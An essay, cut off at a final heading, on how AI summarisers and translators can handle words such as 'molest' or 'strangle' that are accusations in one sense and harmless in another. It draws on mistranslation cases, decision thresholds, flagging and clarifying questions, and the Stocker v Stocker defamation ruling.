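# How AI models should read ambiguous words when one meaning is a serious accusation

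## Words that accuse in one sense and not in another

A few words name a serious crime in one sense and something ordinary in another, and an AI model that translates or summarises a sentence containing one has to decide how to render it. In an invented example, a tenant whose first language is Spanish writes, in English, to the housing office that runs the building: "The caretaker molested me all summer." A language model condenses each of the many letters the office receives into a line or two for the officer who decides what happens next.

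In English, "molest" usually means to abuse sexually, while the Spanish verb *molestar* means to bother. Larousse translates *molestar* as "annoy", "hurt" and "offend" and lists no sexual sense. Jowers (2018), in *They may not mean what you think!*, notes that hotel door signs in Spain read "No molestar" where English ones read "Do not disturb". So the tenant may be reporting months of sexual abuse or complaining about a man who kept knocking on the door about the bins, and "all summer" fits either meaning.

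The *grave reading* of an ambiguous word is the sense in which it is a serious accusation, and the *benign reading* is the sense in which it is not. If a model gives the grave reading when the tenant meant the benign one, it makes a *false accusation*, and the caretaker, who is a nuisance at worst, may face suspension or the police. The opposite error is a *missed accusation*, where the letter is filed with the noise complaints and an abuser keeps his keys to the tenant's flat.

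### How a word comes to have two readings

In *homonymy*, two unrelated meanings share a form by accident. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu 2025) uses the standard example of the river bank and the financial bank. "Rape" is a homonym with one accusatory meaning. The name of the crime comes from a Latin verb for seizing, and the name of the yellow-flowered oil crop comes from a Latin word for turnip, so "there was rape on that farm last year" could mean that the crime was committed there or that the crop was grown there.

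In *polysemy*, a word has several related senses. "Conviction" is an example. According to *False Friends*, published by the American association of court interpreters (NAJIT), it means a belief in a religious context and a criminal record in a legal one. "Her convictions are well known" could be praise or an accusation. Spanish has separate words for the two senses, *convicción* and *condena*, so a translator into Spanish has to choose one meaning.

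Linguists disagree about where homonymy ends and polysemy begins. Speakers differ over which senses are related, as Liu notes, and they may no longer feel a connection between senses that share an origin. Some psycholinguists classify words by whether people store them in one mental entry or several, which moves many words from one class to the other. For a model, the practical difference is probably how much context helps. If the next sentence mentions a tractor, "rape" means the crop, not the crime. Related senses are harder to separate because they tend to appear in the same surroundings; a caretaker can pester a tenant or abuse one in the same stairwell over the same months.

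"Molest" has more than one meaning even in English. FindLaw's law dictionary entry *Molest* lists "annoy, disturb, or persecute" first and the sexual sense second. The first sense is also older; Vocabulary.com's entry for *molest* dates the sexual sense to about 1950. The older sense survives in phrases such as "they continued on their journey unmolested", an example from The Tico Times' *Cunning cognates* (2010), a language column from Costa Rica.

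*False friends* are words in two languages that look or sound alike but differ in meaning, and the caretaker letter contains one that reads as an accusation in English. Current language models often get such pairs wrong. *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) describes a test built from Arabic and Hebrew, which share many similar-looking words. The Hebrew for "bread" and the Arabic for "meat", for instance, come from one root. The model saw a sentence in each language and had to pick whether the Arabic one, the Hebrew one or both made sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered correctly 88.7% of the time when the two words shared a meaning and 57.7% of the time when they were false friends. Some of that gap may come from the test's design, since "both" was always the right answer for words with a shared meaning, and a model that tended to answer "both" would do better on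 those items and worse on the false friends. The letter also differs from the test, where the misused word made the sentence implausible. The tenant's sentence is perfectly good English, so a reader would see the second meaning only by knowing that the writer thinks in Spanish.

*Dialect differences* cause the same problem within a single language. In British English, to "interfere with" a child can mean to touch the child sexually. Britannica Dictionary labels this sense British, though Dictionary.com also lists it in its American section. An American who reads "the uncle interfered with the boy" may picture a meddlesome relative, and a model that takes the mild wording at face value will tend to miss the accusation. The Spanish verb *coger* also varies by region. In Spain, "cogió al niño" means that someone picked the child up. In Mexico and around the River Plate, the verb can also mean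 to have sex, so the same words can describe a crime. That sense is unknown in Spain, according to *Gramática del deseo* (2009), an essay on Mexican Spanish.

"Molest" also has different meanings in English and American law. A judge in England and Wales can issue a "non-molestation order" under the Family Law Act 1996, which forbids someone to threaten, harass or pester a spouse or partner. In American law, Jowers explains, "molestation" most often means a sex crime against a child. The English sense is milder but not harmless, since the order also forbids violence.

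Grammar can also make a sentence an accusation in one reading and not in another. In many dialects of English, "he didn't do nothing to her" is a plain denial, with the second negative reinforcing the first. Someone who applies the rule taught in school, that two negatives cancel out, will read the same words as an accusation. Both people and machines do misread dialect.

### Where a model has to choose

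In computational linguistics, *word-sense disambiguation* means working out from context which sense of a word the writer meant. It comes up in nearly everything language models do with text, but the consequences of a mistake depend on the people involved.

| Task | Who produced the word | Whom the grave reading accuses | Who reads the output | Is anyone there to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The author of a post, letter or document | A third person, or the author | Someone who cannot read the original | Sometimes the author; otherwise another speaker of the language |
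| Transcription | A speaker in an interview, a call or a courtroom | The speaker, or someone the speaker names | Police, lawyers or a court, often much later | The speaker, while the recording runs; later perhaps nobody |
| Summary | The writer of a letter or report | Usually a third person, like the caretaker | An official with little time | Usually the writer, at the cost of a delay |
| Moderation | A user of a platform | Usually that same user | A human moderator or an automatic rule | The user, though often only on appeal |
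| Conversation | The person talking to the model | A third person, or the user | The same person | The user, at once |

Translation is a special case because the reader cannot check it. Science Focus' *Translation errors in police interviews could send innocent people to jail* gives an example from the linguist Filipović's research. A human interpreter translated the Spanish *amigo* as "friend" when the speaker meant something closer to "guy", and an English-speaking officer would conclude that the speaker knew the man. Machine translation involves the same choice. The person accused may also be the one who wrote the original text. Taylor's (2023) *Instagram apologises for adding ‘terrorist’ to some Palestinian user profiles* reports that Meta apologised in 2023 because its automatic translation had added the word "terrorist" to some Palestinian users' innocuous descriptions of themselves.

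A transcriber can write down an ambiguous word such as "molested" and leave its meaning to the reader. This doesn't work when two similar-sounding words fit the recording, or when software converts "didn't do nothing" into standard English and must choose between "didn't do anything" and "did something".

A summariser could also repeat the tenant's own word and write "Tenant states that caretaker molested her." The housing officer would almost certainly take the more serious meaning, because nothing in the summary shows that the tenant's first language was Spanish. Copying the word therefore has the same effect as choosing that meaning, and the officer won't know that another was possible.

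In conversation, a listener can take a few seconds to ask what the speaker meant, but first has to notice that there is something to ask. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, recounts a 2017 traffic stop in Kansas. A state trooper typed "Can I search the car?" into Google Translate, which produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver said yes. The trooper searched the car and found drugs, but a federal court later threw out the evidence because the driver had not clearly consented. The case involved no accusing word, but the same difficulty applies. The two could question each other face to face, but the fluent translation gave neither of them a reason to, and any question the trooper asked would have gone through the same software.

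### The greeting that led to an arrest

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook mistranslated his post. He had shared a photograph of himself smiling, with a coffee and a cigarette, beside a bulldozer on a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The caption was one Arabic word, a morning greeting, which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police questioned him for a few hours, realised their mistake and released him. No officer who knew Arabic had read the post before the arrest, according to the original report, Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017).

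The main facts are well established. A police spokeswoman confirmed to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, that officers had arrested the man "on suspicion of incitement" and soon released him. A Facebook engineering manager told Gizmodo in a statement, quoted in *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, that "our translation systems made an error last week", and apologised to the man and his family. Accounts differ on how much else the police conceded. Haaretz wrote that the district police had confirmed the details and blamed the translation, but Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reported that the police neither confirmed nor denied Haaretz's version.

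Why the software went wrong is less clear, and Facebook's statement did not explain it. The caption was *yusbihuhum*, as spelled in The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017). Readers who knew Arabic discussed it in the comments under *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. One of them explained the word as short for a colloquial blessing, roughly "may God make them spend the morning well". In a dictionary he also found a rare sense of the same verb, "to attack by morning", which he had never seen used. Others suspected a single-letter error. Changing one consonant gives "may he slaughter them", though one would then expect the output to be "slaughter", not the vaguer "hurt". Another possibility is a dropped consonant, which gives a verb that can mean "hurt" and so at least matches the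 English output.

If the software picked the rare dictionary sense, the caption was a case of polysemy, and the system gave far too much weight to a meaning that hardly anyone uses. Either a better estimate of the most likely reading or a note that the word had two senses would have prevented the arrest. If the software in effect read a different word, the caption was not ambiguous in that way, and a system that looks up the senses of the word on the page would have found no accusatory sense to warn about. The explanation in which a single-letter change leads to "hurt" seems to fit the English output more naturally, but nobody outside Facebook could check.

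The police did look at context, but it misled them. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photograph seemed to confirm the translation. Someone who read the post as "good morning" would have seen a man at his workplace. The man could have explained his post in a sentence, but the police asked him only after they had arrested him. Any colleague who knew everyday Arabic could have explained it without him.

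### Four policies

A model can handle such a word in four ways. It can judge from context which sense the writer most likely meant and report only that one. It can assume the benign sense unless the text makes the serious one plain. It can add a *flag*, a note telling the reader that the word has two senses and what they are. Or it can ask the writer or the user a *clarifying question* about which sense was meant before anyone acts on the output.

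Under the likeliest-reading policy, the model summarizes the caretaker letter as either "tenant reports sexual abuse" or "tenant complains of being pestered", depending on which meaning it judges more probable. Under the benign default, it writes the complaint about pestering. If it flags the ambiguity, it might write: "Tenant writes that the caretaker 'molested' her; this may mean sexual abuse or, if she is translating from Spanish, bothering." Under the fourth policy, it sends the tenant a short message asking what the caretaker did. The best policy depends on how probable each reading is and how much harm each error would do.

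Both errors can do serious harm. The construction worker was held for some hours over a greeting, and he took the post down afterwards. A caretaker falsely accused of sexual abuse could lose his job and his reputation, even if the office corrects the error within the week. *Cultural issues in disclosures of child sexual abuse* (Fontes and Plummer, 2010) describes what can happen when adults do not act on a true report. In one case, a 12-year-old girl in the United States told adults that her stepfather was abusing her. Her mother and their Baptist minister did not believe her, and the minister beat her with a paddle every week for a year and a half for saying so. Prosecutors eventually charged the stepfather with criminal sexual assault. Those adults understood the girl's words and rejected them, which is worse than misreading a letter. But a tenant whose report of abuse reaches the housing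 office as a complaint about pestering is also left living in a building where the man still works, even though she told someone in authority.

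## How costs and probabilities settle the choice

A model that summarises the caretaker letter can't determine what the tenant meant, but it can estimate how likely each meaning is. Let *p* be the probability that she meant the grave reading. If *p* is 0.3, then among a hundred letters with the same wording and the same clues about the writer, about thirty would be reports of sexual abuse and about seventy would be complaints about a nuisance. This is not the probability that the caretaker did what she describes, which is for whoever investigates to establish.

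The other two quantities are *A*, the cost of a false accusation, and *M*, the cost of a missed one. They can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. The examples below take *A* = 100 and *M* = 50, so a false accusation counts as twice as bad as a missed one. These figures are made up, and plenty of people would put *M* above *A*.

### Two readings and a threshold

Suppose for now that the model must pick one of the two readings. In 100 letters at p = 0.3, always choosing the grave reading produces 70 false accusations, which cost 7,000, or 70 per letter. Always choosing the benign reading produces 30 missed accusations, which cost 1,500, or 15 per letter. The average per letter is the *expected cost* of the choice. For any p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × A for the grave reading and p × M for the benign one.

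As p rises, the grave reading gets cheaper and the benign reading gets dearer. They cost the same when

(1 − p) × A = p × M.

Multiplying out the left side gives A − pA = pM, so A = p(A + M), and the *threshold* is

p = A / (A + M).

The grave reading has the lower expected cost only when its probability is above the threshold. The threshold for the caretaker letter is 100/150, or about 0.67. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for any choice between acting and holding back. In one example, a university must decide whether to offer a struggling student help. Unnecessary help costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. The university should therefore offer help whenever the probability of dropout is above 0.09, even if the student will probably stay.

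When A and M are equal, the threshold is one half, and the model should give the likelier reading. The likeliest-reading policy therefore implicitly treats the two errors as equally bad. The benign default makes sense when A is much larger than M, because the threshold is then close to 1.

Lawyers have argued about such a threshold for decades. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that letting ten guilty people go free is better than making one innocent person suffer. In 1967 the legal scholar John Kaplan treated the remark as a ratio of costs, as Jellema (2025) explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*. With A = 10 and M = 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. According to Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, some people who try to quantify "beyond reasonable doubt" arrive at roughly that number. Voltaire would have acquitted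 two guilty people to spare one innocent, which gives 0.67, the same threshold as in the caretaker letter. Benjamin Franklin would have acquitted a hundred, which gives 0.99.

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a threshold of 0.91 can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not just ten to one, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart. The ratio of missed to false accusations varies in the same way when a model reads letters. If an office receives a hundred letters that each have a p of 0.95, a model with a 0.91 threshold gives the grave reading to all of them, making about five false accusations and missing none. If each letter has a p of 0.5, the model misses about fifty accusations and makes no false ones. So an office can't check whether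 its model is using the right threshold just by counting the two kinds of error.

Kaplan's version also leaves out the value of correct decisions, which several legal scholars have criticised. The formula still works if A and M are differences: A is how much worse a false accusation is than a correct benign reading, and M is how much worse a missed accusation is than a correct grave reading. Jellema gives an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who scored a correct acquittal at 0, a correct conviction at 1, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. The false conviction is still ten times as bad as the false acquittal, but A is now 10 and M is 2, so the threshold falls to 10/12, or 83%. Other reasonable scores for the correct outcomes put the threshold anywhere from 55% to 95%, even with Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. The caretaker figures avoid this problem by setting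 both correct readings at zero.

The ten-to-one ratio is disputed. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that Blackstone's principle has no fully persuasive justification today. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020) defines reasonable doubt as whatever standard gives the lowest expected social cost from wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals together. This definition still sets the threshold by weighing the two errors, but it doesn't fix the ratio between them. The ratio probably should stay open for a summary of a letter, because a conviction ends in punishment, while a summary usually starts an inquiry that may still uncover the mistake.

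### Adding a flag

A model can leave an ambiguous word unresolved by flagging it, whereas a criminal court must reach a verdict and, as Ross puts it, "cannot end its work with a 'maybe'". Engineers who build classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, have studied a similar option since the 1950s and 1960s, when they wanted machines to skip items the machines were likely to misclassify. The classic treatment is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states *Chow's rule* as follows: withhold an answer whenever the expected cost of the best available answer is higher than the cost of withholding.

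The simplest case has two categories, errors that each cost 1, and a cost of 0.2 for withholding. The classifier should answer "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise withhold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. The answer is "yes" at both 0.88 and 0.96, for example. A model that reads ambiguous words likewise only has to determine which side of a boundary the probability is on.

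For the caretaker letter, the errors have different costs, and the cost of a flag depends on what the tenant meant. If she meant pestering, a flag costs 10, because an officer now suspects a man who did nothing worse than knock on the door. If she meant abuse, it costs 5, because the officer may hesitate before acting. If p is the probability that she meant abuse, the expected cost of a flag is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p.

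| Action | Cost if she meant abuse | Cost if she meant pestering | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the grave reading | 0 | 100 | 100(1 − p) |
| Give the benign reading | 50 | 0 | 50p |
| Flag the word | 5 | 10 | 10 − 5p |

Flagging the ambiguity has a lower expected loss than choosing the benign reading once p passes 0.18, and a lower expected loss than choosing the grave reading until p reaches about 0.95. This replaces the single threshold at 0.67 with a wide band in which the model should commit to neither meaning. Even if a false accusation is only twice as bad as a missed one, the model shouldn't accuse at 0.7 or 0.8 when it can raise a flag that does little harm.

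A flag can also cost too much to use. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the rule for errors of unequal cost. If withholding costs the same whatever the truth is, it is worth doing only when that cost is below A × M / (A + M). Here that limit is 5,000/150, or about 33. Either reading has this same expected cost at p = 0.67, where choosing between them costs the most, so a flag that costs more is worse than at least one of the readings at every p.

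The figures in the table assume that officers understand a flag as raising a possibility. Some may instead treat "this may mean sexual abuse" as a finding of sexual abuse. The more often that happens, the closer the cost of a flag comes to the full cost of a false accusation in cases where the tenant meant pestering. At p = 0.3, the benign reading becomes the better choice once that cost rises from 10 to about 19, so the case for flagging depends quite heavily on how people respond to flags.

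Setting a cost for a flag is hard because, as Franc and colleagues note, the cost of withholding may come in different units from the cost of an error, such as an officer's extra ten minutes and a caretaker's lost job. They describe two ways around this. One is to cap the average error cost among the answers the classifier gives, and then answer as many items as possible. The other is to fix the share of items it must answer, and then minimize the average error cost among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule. The classifier works out the expected cost of its best answer for each item and withholds on the items where that cost is highest.

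An office that can't estimate the cost of a flag can still say how many flagged letters its staff have time to check. Suppose there are three letters, with p at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and staff have time to check only one. The better readings of these letters have expected costs of 15, 30 and 10, so the model should flag the letter at 0.6, which has the highest.

### Adding a question

If the model can reach the tenant, it can ask her what the caretaker did. An answer is useful only if it might change what the model does next. The *value of information* measures that usefulness. In terms of costs, it is

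the expected cost of the best action now − the average expected cost of the best action after hearing the answer.

The average covers all the answers she might give, each weighted by how likely it is. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models and credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Their rule is to ask only when the value of information is greater than the burden of asking. They contrast it with the common practice of asking whenever a model's confidence falls below a fixed level. That level doesn't change with the stakes, so at the same confidence a model would ask about a shirt size as readily as about a crime.

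In the caretaker example, asking has a cost of 4, which covers the delay and the tenant's trouble in describing again something that may have been painful. Thirty per cent of tenants don't reply, and the model then takes the best of the other three actions. When a tenant replies, we assume that her answer settles the matter with no further cost. The expected cost of asking is therefore 4 plus 0.3 times the expected cost of the best other action.

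At p = 0.3, the best alternative to asking is to flag the word, which has an expected cost of 8.5. Asking removes that cost 70% of the time, so the value of information is 0.7 × 8.5 = 5.95. This is more than the cost of the question itself, which is 4, so the model should ask. The total expected cost of asking is 4 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 6.55.

| Expected cost | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.97 | p = 0.1, with M = 500 |
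|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave reading | 90 | 70 | 3 | 90 |
| Benign reading | 5 | 15 | 48.5 | 50 |
| Flag | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.15 | 9.5 |
| Ask | 5.5 | 6.55 | 4.9 | 6.85 |
| Best action | Benign reading | Ask | Grave reading | Ask |

Each of the four policies is best for some range of p. With M = 50, the model should give the benign reading when p is below about 0.11, ask between 0.11 and 0.86, flag between 0.86 and 0.95, and give the grave reading above 0.95. Flagging has a narrow range because asking is little trouble here and most tenants answer. If the letter is anonymous, nobody can ask, and flagging is best across the whole middle of the scale.

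The last column raises M to 500 and leaves the flag's costs unchanged. This may understate them, since an officer's hesitation also does more harm when the abuse is worse. If the flag's cost when she meant abuse also rises tenfold, to 50, asking still costs less than the flag, at 8.2 compared with 14.

The calculation also assumes that tenants are equally likely to reply whatever they meant, but a woman who has reported abuse may be afraid to reply, or the caretaker may handle her post. Suppose that 60% of tenants who meant abuse don't reply, against 20% of those who meant pestering, and that p starts at 0.15. Of 100 tenants, 15 meant abuse and 9 of them don't reply, while 85 meant pestering and 17 of them don't reply. So 9 of the 26 silent tenants meant abuse, which raises p to about 0.35. Before asking, the benign reading was the best fallback, at 7.5 against 9.25 for the flag. After the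 silence, the flag is much better, at about 8.3 against 17.3 for the benign reading. An office that closes a complaint because the tenant never wrote back ignores the increased chance that she meant abuse.

### Keeping the stakes out of the probability

Only M changes between the first and last columns of the table. The best action changes from accepting the benign reading to asking a question, but p stays at 0.1, because the harm that abuse does is not evidence of what this tenant meant by "molested". It is easy to let that harm affect the estimate of p. When people say "we have to assume the worst", they may mean that they will act as if the worst were true, or that they now think it more likely.

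Raising the probability because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice. If M = 500 and the model can only choose between the two readings, the threshold is 100/600, or about 0.17. At p = 0.1, the benign reading has an expected cost of 50 and the grave reading 90, so the benign reading is better. The 50 already includes the high cost of a missed accusation. If the model raises p to 0.2 because sexual abuse is so serious, the grave reading seems better, at 80 against 100 for the benign one. The model then accuses the caretaker, at a true expected cost of 90 instead of 50.

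Yamin and colleagues base their test of language models on this separation. They first ask a model for a probability without mentioning actions or payoffs. Then, in a new conversation with the same evidence, they describe the payoffs and ask for both a probability and a decision. A consistent model gives roughly the same probability both times, but the small models they tested often did not.

Mixing the two also makes a probability useless to anyone who weighs the mistakes differently. Jellema describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, software that rates how likely people are to reoffend. Its designers made it err towards overestimating risk, because they considered underestimating it worse. A judge who sees the resulting label can't tell how much of it reflects the evidence and how much reflects the designers' view of which mistake is worse. Readers would have the same problem if a summariser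 wrote "probable abuse" for a letter it gave a 0.3 probability of reporting abuse. If it wrote "about three chances in ten" instead, the housing officer, the police and a social worker could each apply their own threshold. Someone could also check the model's *calibration*, meaning whether about three in ten such letters turn out to report abuse.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe raised the possibility that a cost may itself depend on the probability. Convicting an innocent person on weak evidence may be worse than convicting one on strong evidence, and the same could be true of accusing a caretaker. Tribe thought there might be two thresholds if each cost changes linearly with the probability, but DeKay showed that there is still only one. The method therefore still works in that case, although the threshold is harder to calculate than A/(A + M).

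### When people disagree about the costs

A model can't calculate the threshold without knowing both costs. Yamin and colleagues tested this by replacing one or both costs in some of the problems with an irrelevant sentence. The correct response to those problems is to give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. Most real letters also leave out the costs, since no tenant or housing office writes down the cost of a false accusation.

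Asking people how bad each error is doesn't settle the matter. In *Constraints on Restraints*, Scurich and John asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists which was worse, using straps or other devices to restrain a patient unnecessarily or failing to restrain one who needed it. According to Jellema, the median former patient considered one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain, while the median psychiatrist considered one failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. The threshold formula gives 0.99 for the patients' answer and 0.125 for the psychiatrists'. Averaging the two would produce a threshold that neither group accepts.

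Disagreement about these costs often doesn't change the best action. At p = 0.3, with the costs of flagging and asking as before, asking is best for any M above about 19 and any A above about 8. People who put M at 50 and people who put it at 5,000 can therefore agree that the model should message the tenant. At p = 0.1 the disagreement matters more, because the best action switches from the benign reading to asking when M passes about 57. An office that has settled on 50 is close to that threshold and should check its estimate more carefully. It is therefore useful to give each cost a range, find the values at which the best action changes, and debate a cost only if one of those values falls within its range.

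When people disagree about the costs, *minimax regret* offers a way to choose without settling who is right. An action's regret, on one view of the costs, is its expected cost minus that of the best action on that view. The method picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose p = 0.1, and half the office puts M at 50 while the other half puts it at 500. They will still disagree if the tenant doesn't reply, so they have to choose a fallback in advance, and asking becomes two separate actions, one for each fallback.

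| Action | Expected cost if M = 50 | Regret | Expected cost if M = 500 | Regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave reading | 90 | 85 | 90 | 83.15 | 85 |
| Benign reading | 5 | 0 | 50 | 43.15 | 43.15 |
| Flag | 9.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 2.65 | 4.5 |
| Ask; benign reading if no reply | 5.5 | 0.5 | 19 | 12.15 | 12.15 |
| Ask; flag if no reply | 6.85 | 1.85 | 6.85 | 0 | 1.85 |

Asking and then flagging has the smallest worst case, at 1.85. Even people who put M at 50, and would have chosen the benign reading, lose very little by asking and flagging instead. If nobody can ask, flagging is the best option.

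The result depends on which views the office includes, so each side has a reason to exaggerate. If the two sides had set M at 10 and 100, the benign reading would have had the smallest worst regret, at 3.15, followed by asking and falling back on the benign reading, at 3.3. Both sides also need to state their costs in a common unit. A ratio such as 141 to 1 is enough to set a threshold, but comparing one person's regret with another's requires the costs themselves, because costs of 141 and 1 give different regrets from costs of 1,410 and 10.

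Jellema suggests another approach, which is to work out the probability threshold that a set of costs implies and revise the costs if the threshold looks unreasonable. He tries this on an imaginary law for detaining repeat violent offenders. He first assumes that releasing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about a 10% chance that the person is dangerous. That seems far too low to him, so he decides that he overstated the difference and arrives at about 50%. A housing office could do the same. If it says that a missed accusation is ten times as bad as a false one, and the model must choose one reading, the model would report a caretaker for sexual abuse once the chance that the message means this reaches one in eleven. The weakness is that people can keep adjusting the costs until they get the answer they wanted, but they at least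 have to write the costs down, where others can object to them.

It also matters who decides how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Jellema notes that an expert may know more about the consequences of a mistake, while lawmakers and courts have the authority to decide which consequences count for more. A company that trains a summariser has neither the housing officer's knowledge of the building nor a legislature's authority. If it builds one threshold into the model, it makes that decision for every office that uses the model, usually without telling them. It could instead have the model report its probability and let each office decide how much each mistake matters.

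## The case for the likeliest reading

A company that doesn't want to decide how bad each error is can have its model report the most likely reading, however serious or harmless. In its summary, the model reports sexual abuse if the tenant goes on to describe the caretaker touching her, and a nuisance if she complains about drilling at seven in the morning.

The main advantage of choosing the likeliest reading is that no other policy is wrong less often when a model has to pick one reading and its probabilities are accurate. The policy also passes on true accusations that a more cautious model would leave out. Suppose that p, the probability that the writer meant abuse, is 0.8 for each of a hundred letters, and a cautious model reports abuse only when p is at least 0.91. It writes "pestered" for all hundred letters, so it records eighty women's reports of abuse as complaints about a nuisance.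 The likeliest-reading policy would report all eighty correctly, but it would also make twenty false accusations.

### Going by the evidence

The policy rests on *evidentialism*, the philosophical view that what you should believe depends only on the evidence. Basu's *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2021), which later argues against this view, illustrates it with the example of a drug. Share prices and the wish for a quick cure have no bearing on whether the drug works, so they shouldn't affect whether anyone believes it does. By the same standard, the damage a false accusation would do to the caretaker has no bearing on what the tenant meant.

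Friendship seems to be an exception. The philosopher Sarah Stroud argues that a good friend who hears a disturbing story about you should sometimes resist believing it, even if the evidence supports it. Gardiner discusses this argument in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* and defends evidentialism against moral encroachment, the related claim that a belief needs more evidence when it might wrong someone. Even if friends owe each other this loyalty, a housing office has no reason to want software that is loyal to the caretaker or the tenant.

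Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, applies the same standard to what people say. He argues that, with some exceptions, it is morally wrong to assert something your evidence doesn't support, and that you shouldn't believe what you may not assert. The rule about assertion matters more for a summariser, because other people act on what it writes. If the evidence points to abuse, writing "pestered" to spare the caretaker breaks that rule.

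But evidentialism alone doesn't fully justify adopting the likeliest reading. At p = 0.6, the evidence supports thinking that the tenant probably meant abuse. The summary "tenant reports sexual abuse" leaves out the "probably", and someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to do that. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, which Basu repeats, we should want stronger evidence that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe than that a machine for stamping belt buckles works. An evidentialist can therefore ignore the stakes when estimating p and still consider them when deciding whether p is high enough to state one reading as fact.

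### "He tried to strangle me"

English courts have to give an ambiguous accusation a single meaning when someone sues over it. One such case, *Stocker v Stocker*, reached the UK Supreme Court, where Lord Kerr (2019) wrote the unanimous judgment. In December 2012, Nicola Stocker had told the new partner of her former husband, Ronald, on Facebook that he had "tried to strangle" her. She also mentioned threats, "gun issues" and a non-molestation order that the police thought he had broken. Ronald sued her for defamation (damaging someone's reputation with a false statement), saying that she had accused him of trying to kill her. She said that readers would take her to mean that he had gripped her neck violently and made her fear for her life.

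Even the milder reading describes a serious assault. The difference mattered because she had a good chance of proving the milder accusation but very little chance of proving the more serious one.

Before he heard any argument about the meaning, the trial judge, Mr Justice Mitting, suggested that both sides look up "strangle" in the Oxford English Dictionary. It gave two senses: to kill by squeezing the throat, and to squeeze the neck or throat painfully. He reasoned that "he strangled me" would have had the second sense, because she was alive to write it. But she had written "tried", which he took to mean that her husband had failed. The police had found marks on her neck, so her husband had succeeded in squeezing it. That left only the first sense, so the judge concluded that she had accused her husband of trying to kill her.

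He then found that Mr Stocker had never meant to kill her. He accepted that police officers had seen red marks on her neck two hours afterwards, and that her husband had committed at least common assault, but he thought the aim had been to silence her. Her post therefore overstated what had happened, and her defence that it was true failed. Because he had taken the graver reading from the dictionary, the woman who had been attacked had to prove an accusation that she said she had never made.

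The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. It said that dictionaries have no place in working out what such words mean, but that the judge had used one only as a check. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Kerr pointed out that the trial judge's reasoning made "he tried to strangle me" a worse accusation than "he strangled me". He also rejected the idea that trying implies failing, since someone who says "I tried to regain my breath" may well have regained it. The judge had defined "strangle" on its own and only then read it together with "tried".

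The proper test is how an ordinary reasonable reader of that publication would understand the words. This reader can read between the lines and is neither naive nor unduly suspicious. A reader of a Facebook post scrolls quickly and doesn't analyse each word. Kerr concluded that such a reader, knowing that Mrs Stocker was alive, would have understood her to mean that her husband had grabbed her by the throat and applied force. If she had meant that he tried to kill her, she could have said so. On that reading, she had proved enough for her defence to succeed.

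The test favours reading the sentence as a whole, in light of the medium and what readers know about the writer. It doesn't favour harmless meanings, and Kerr says that a court need not choose an innocent meaning just because one is available. Mitting's method was closer to that of a simple program that lists a word's senses and crosses them off until one is left. A model that follows the likeliest-reading policy well would instead read the sentence as the Supreme Court did.

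The test depends on how readers understand the words, however, regardless of what the writer intended. That makes sense in defamation, because the harm to a reputation depends on what readers believe. But the housing office needs to know what the tenant meant. An ordinary English-speaking officer would take "molested" to mean sexual abuse, so the test would give that reading even if the tenant's Spanish made "pestered" the more likely meaning. A summariser should consider context, as the court does, but use it to work out what the writer meant.

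The case also gives reason to be wary of confidence. The Court of Appeal called the trial judge's reasoning "sound", while Kerr called the opposite conclusion about the same few words "inescapable". *Imaginary readers and real victims*, a commentary by barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, raises the concern that judges who choose the meaning may do so in ways that silence victims of abuse. It asks why the imagined reader shouldn't be someone who notices the history of domestic abuse behind such a post. A model's idea of the ordinary reader could also be skewed, which would make its probabilities wrong, and the policy does nothing to correct that.

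### How American courts read ambiguous words

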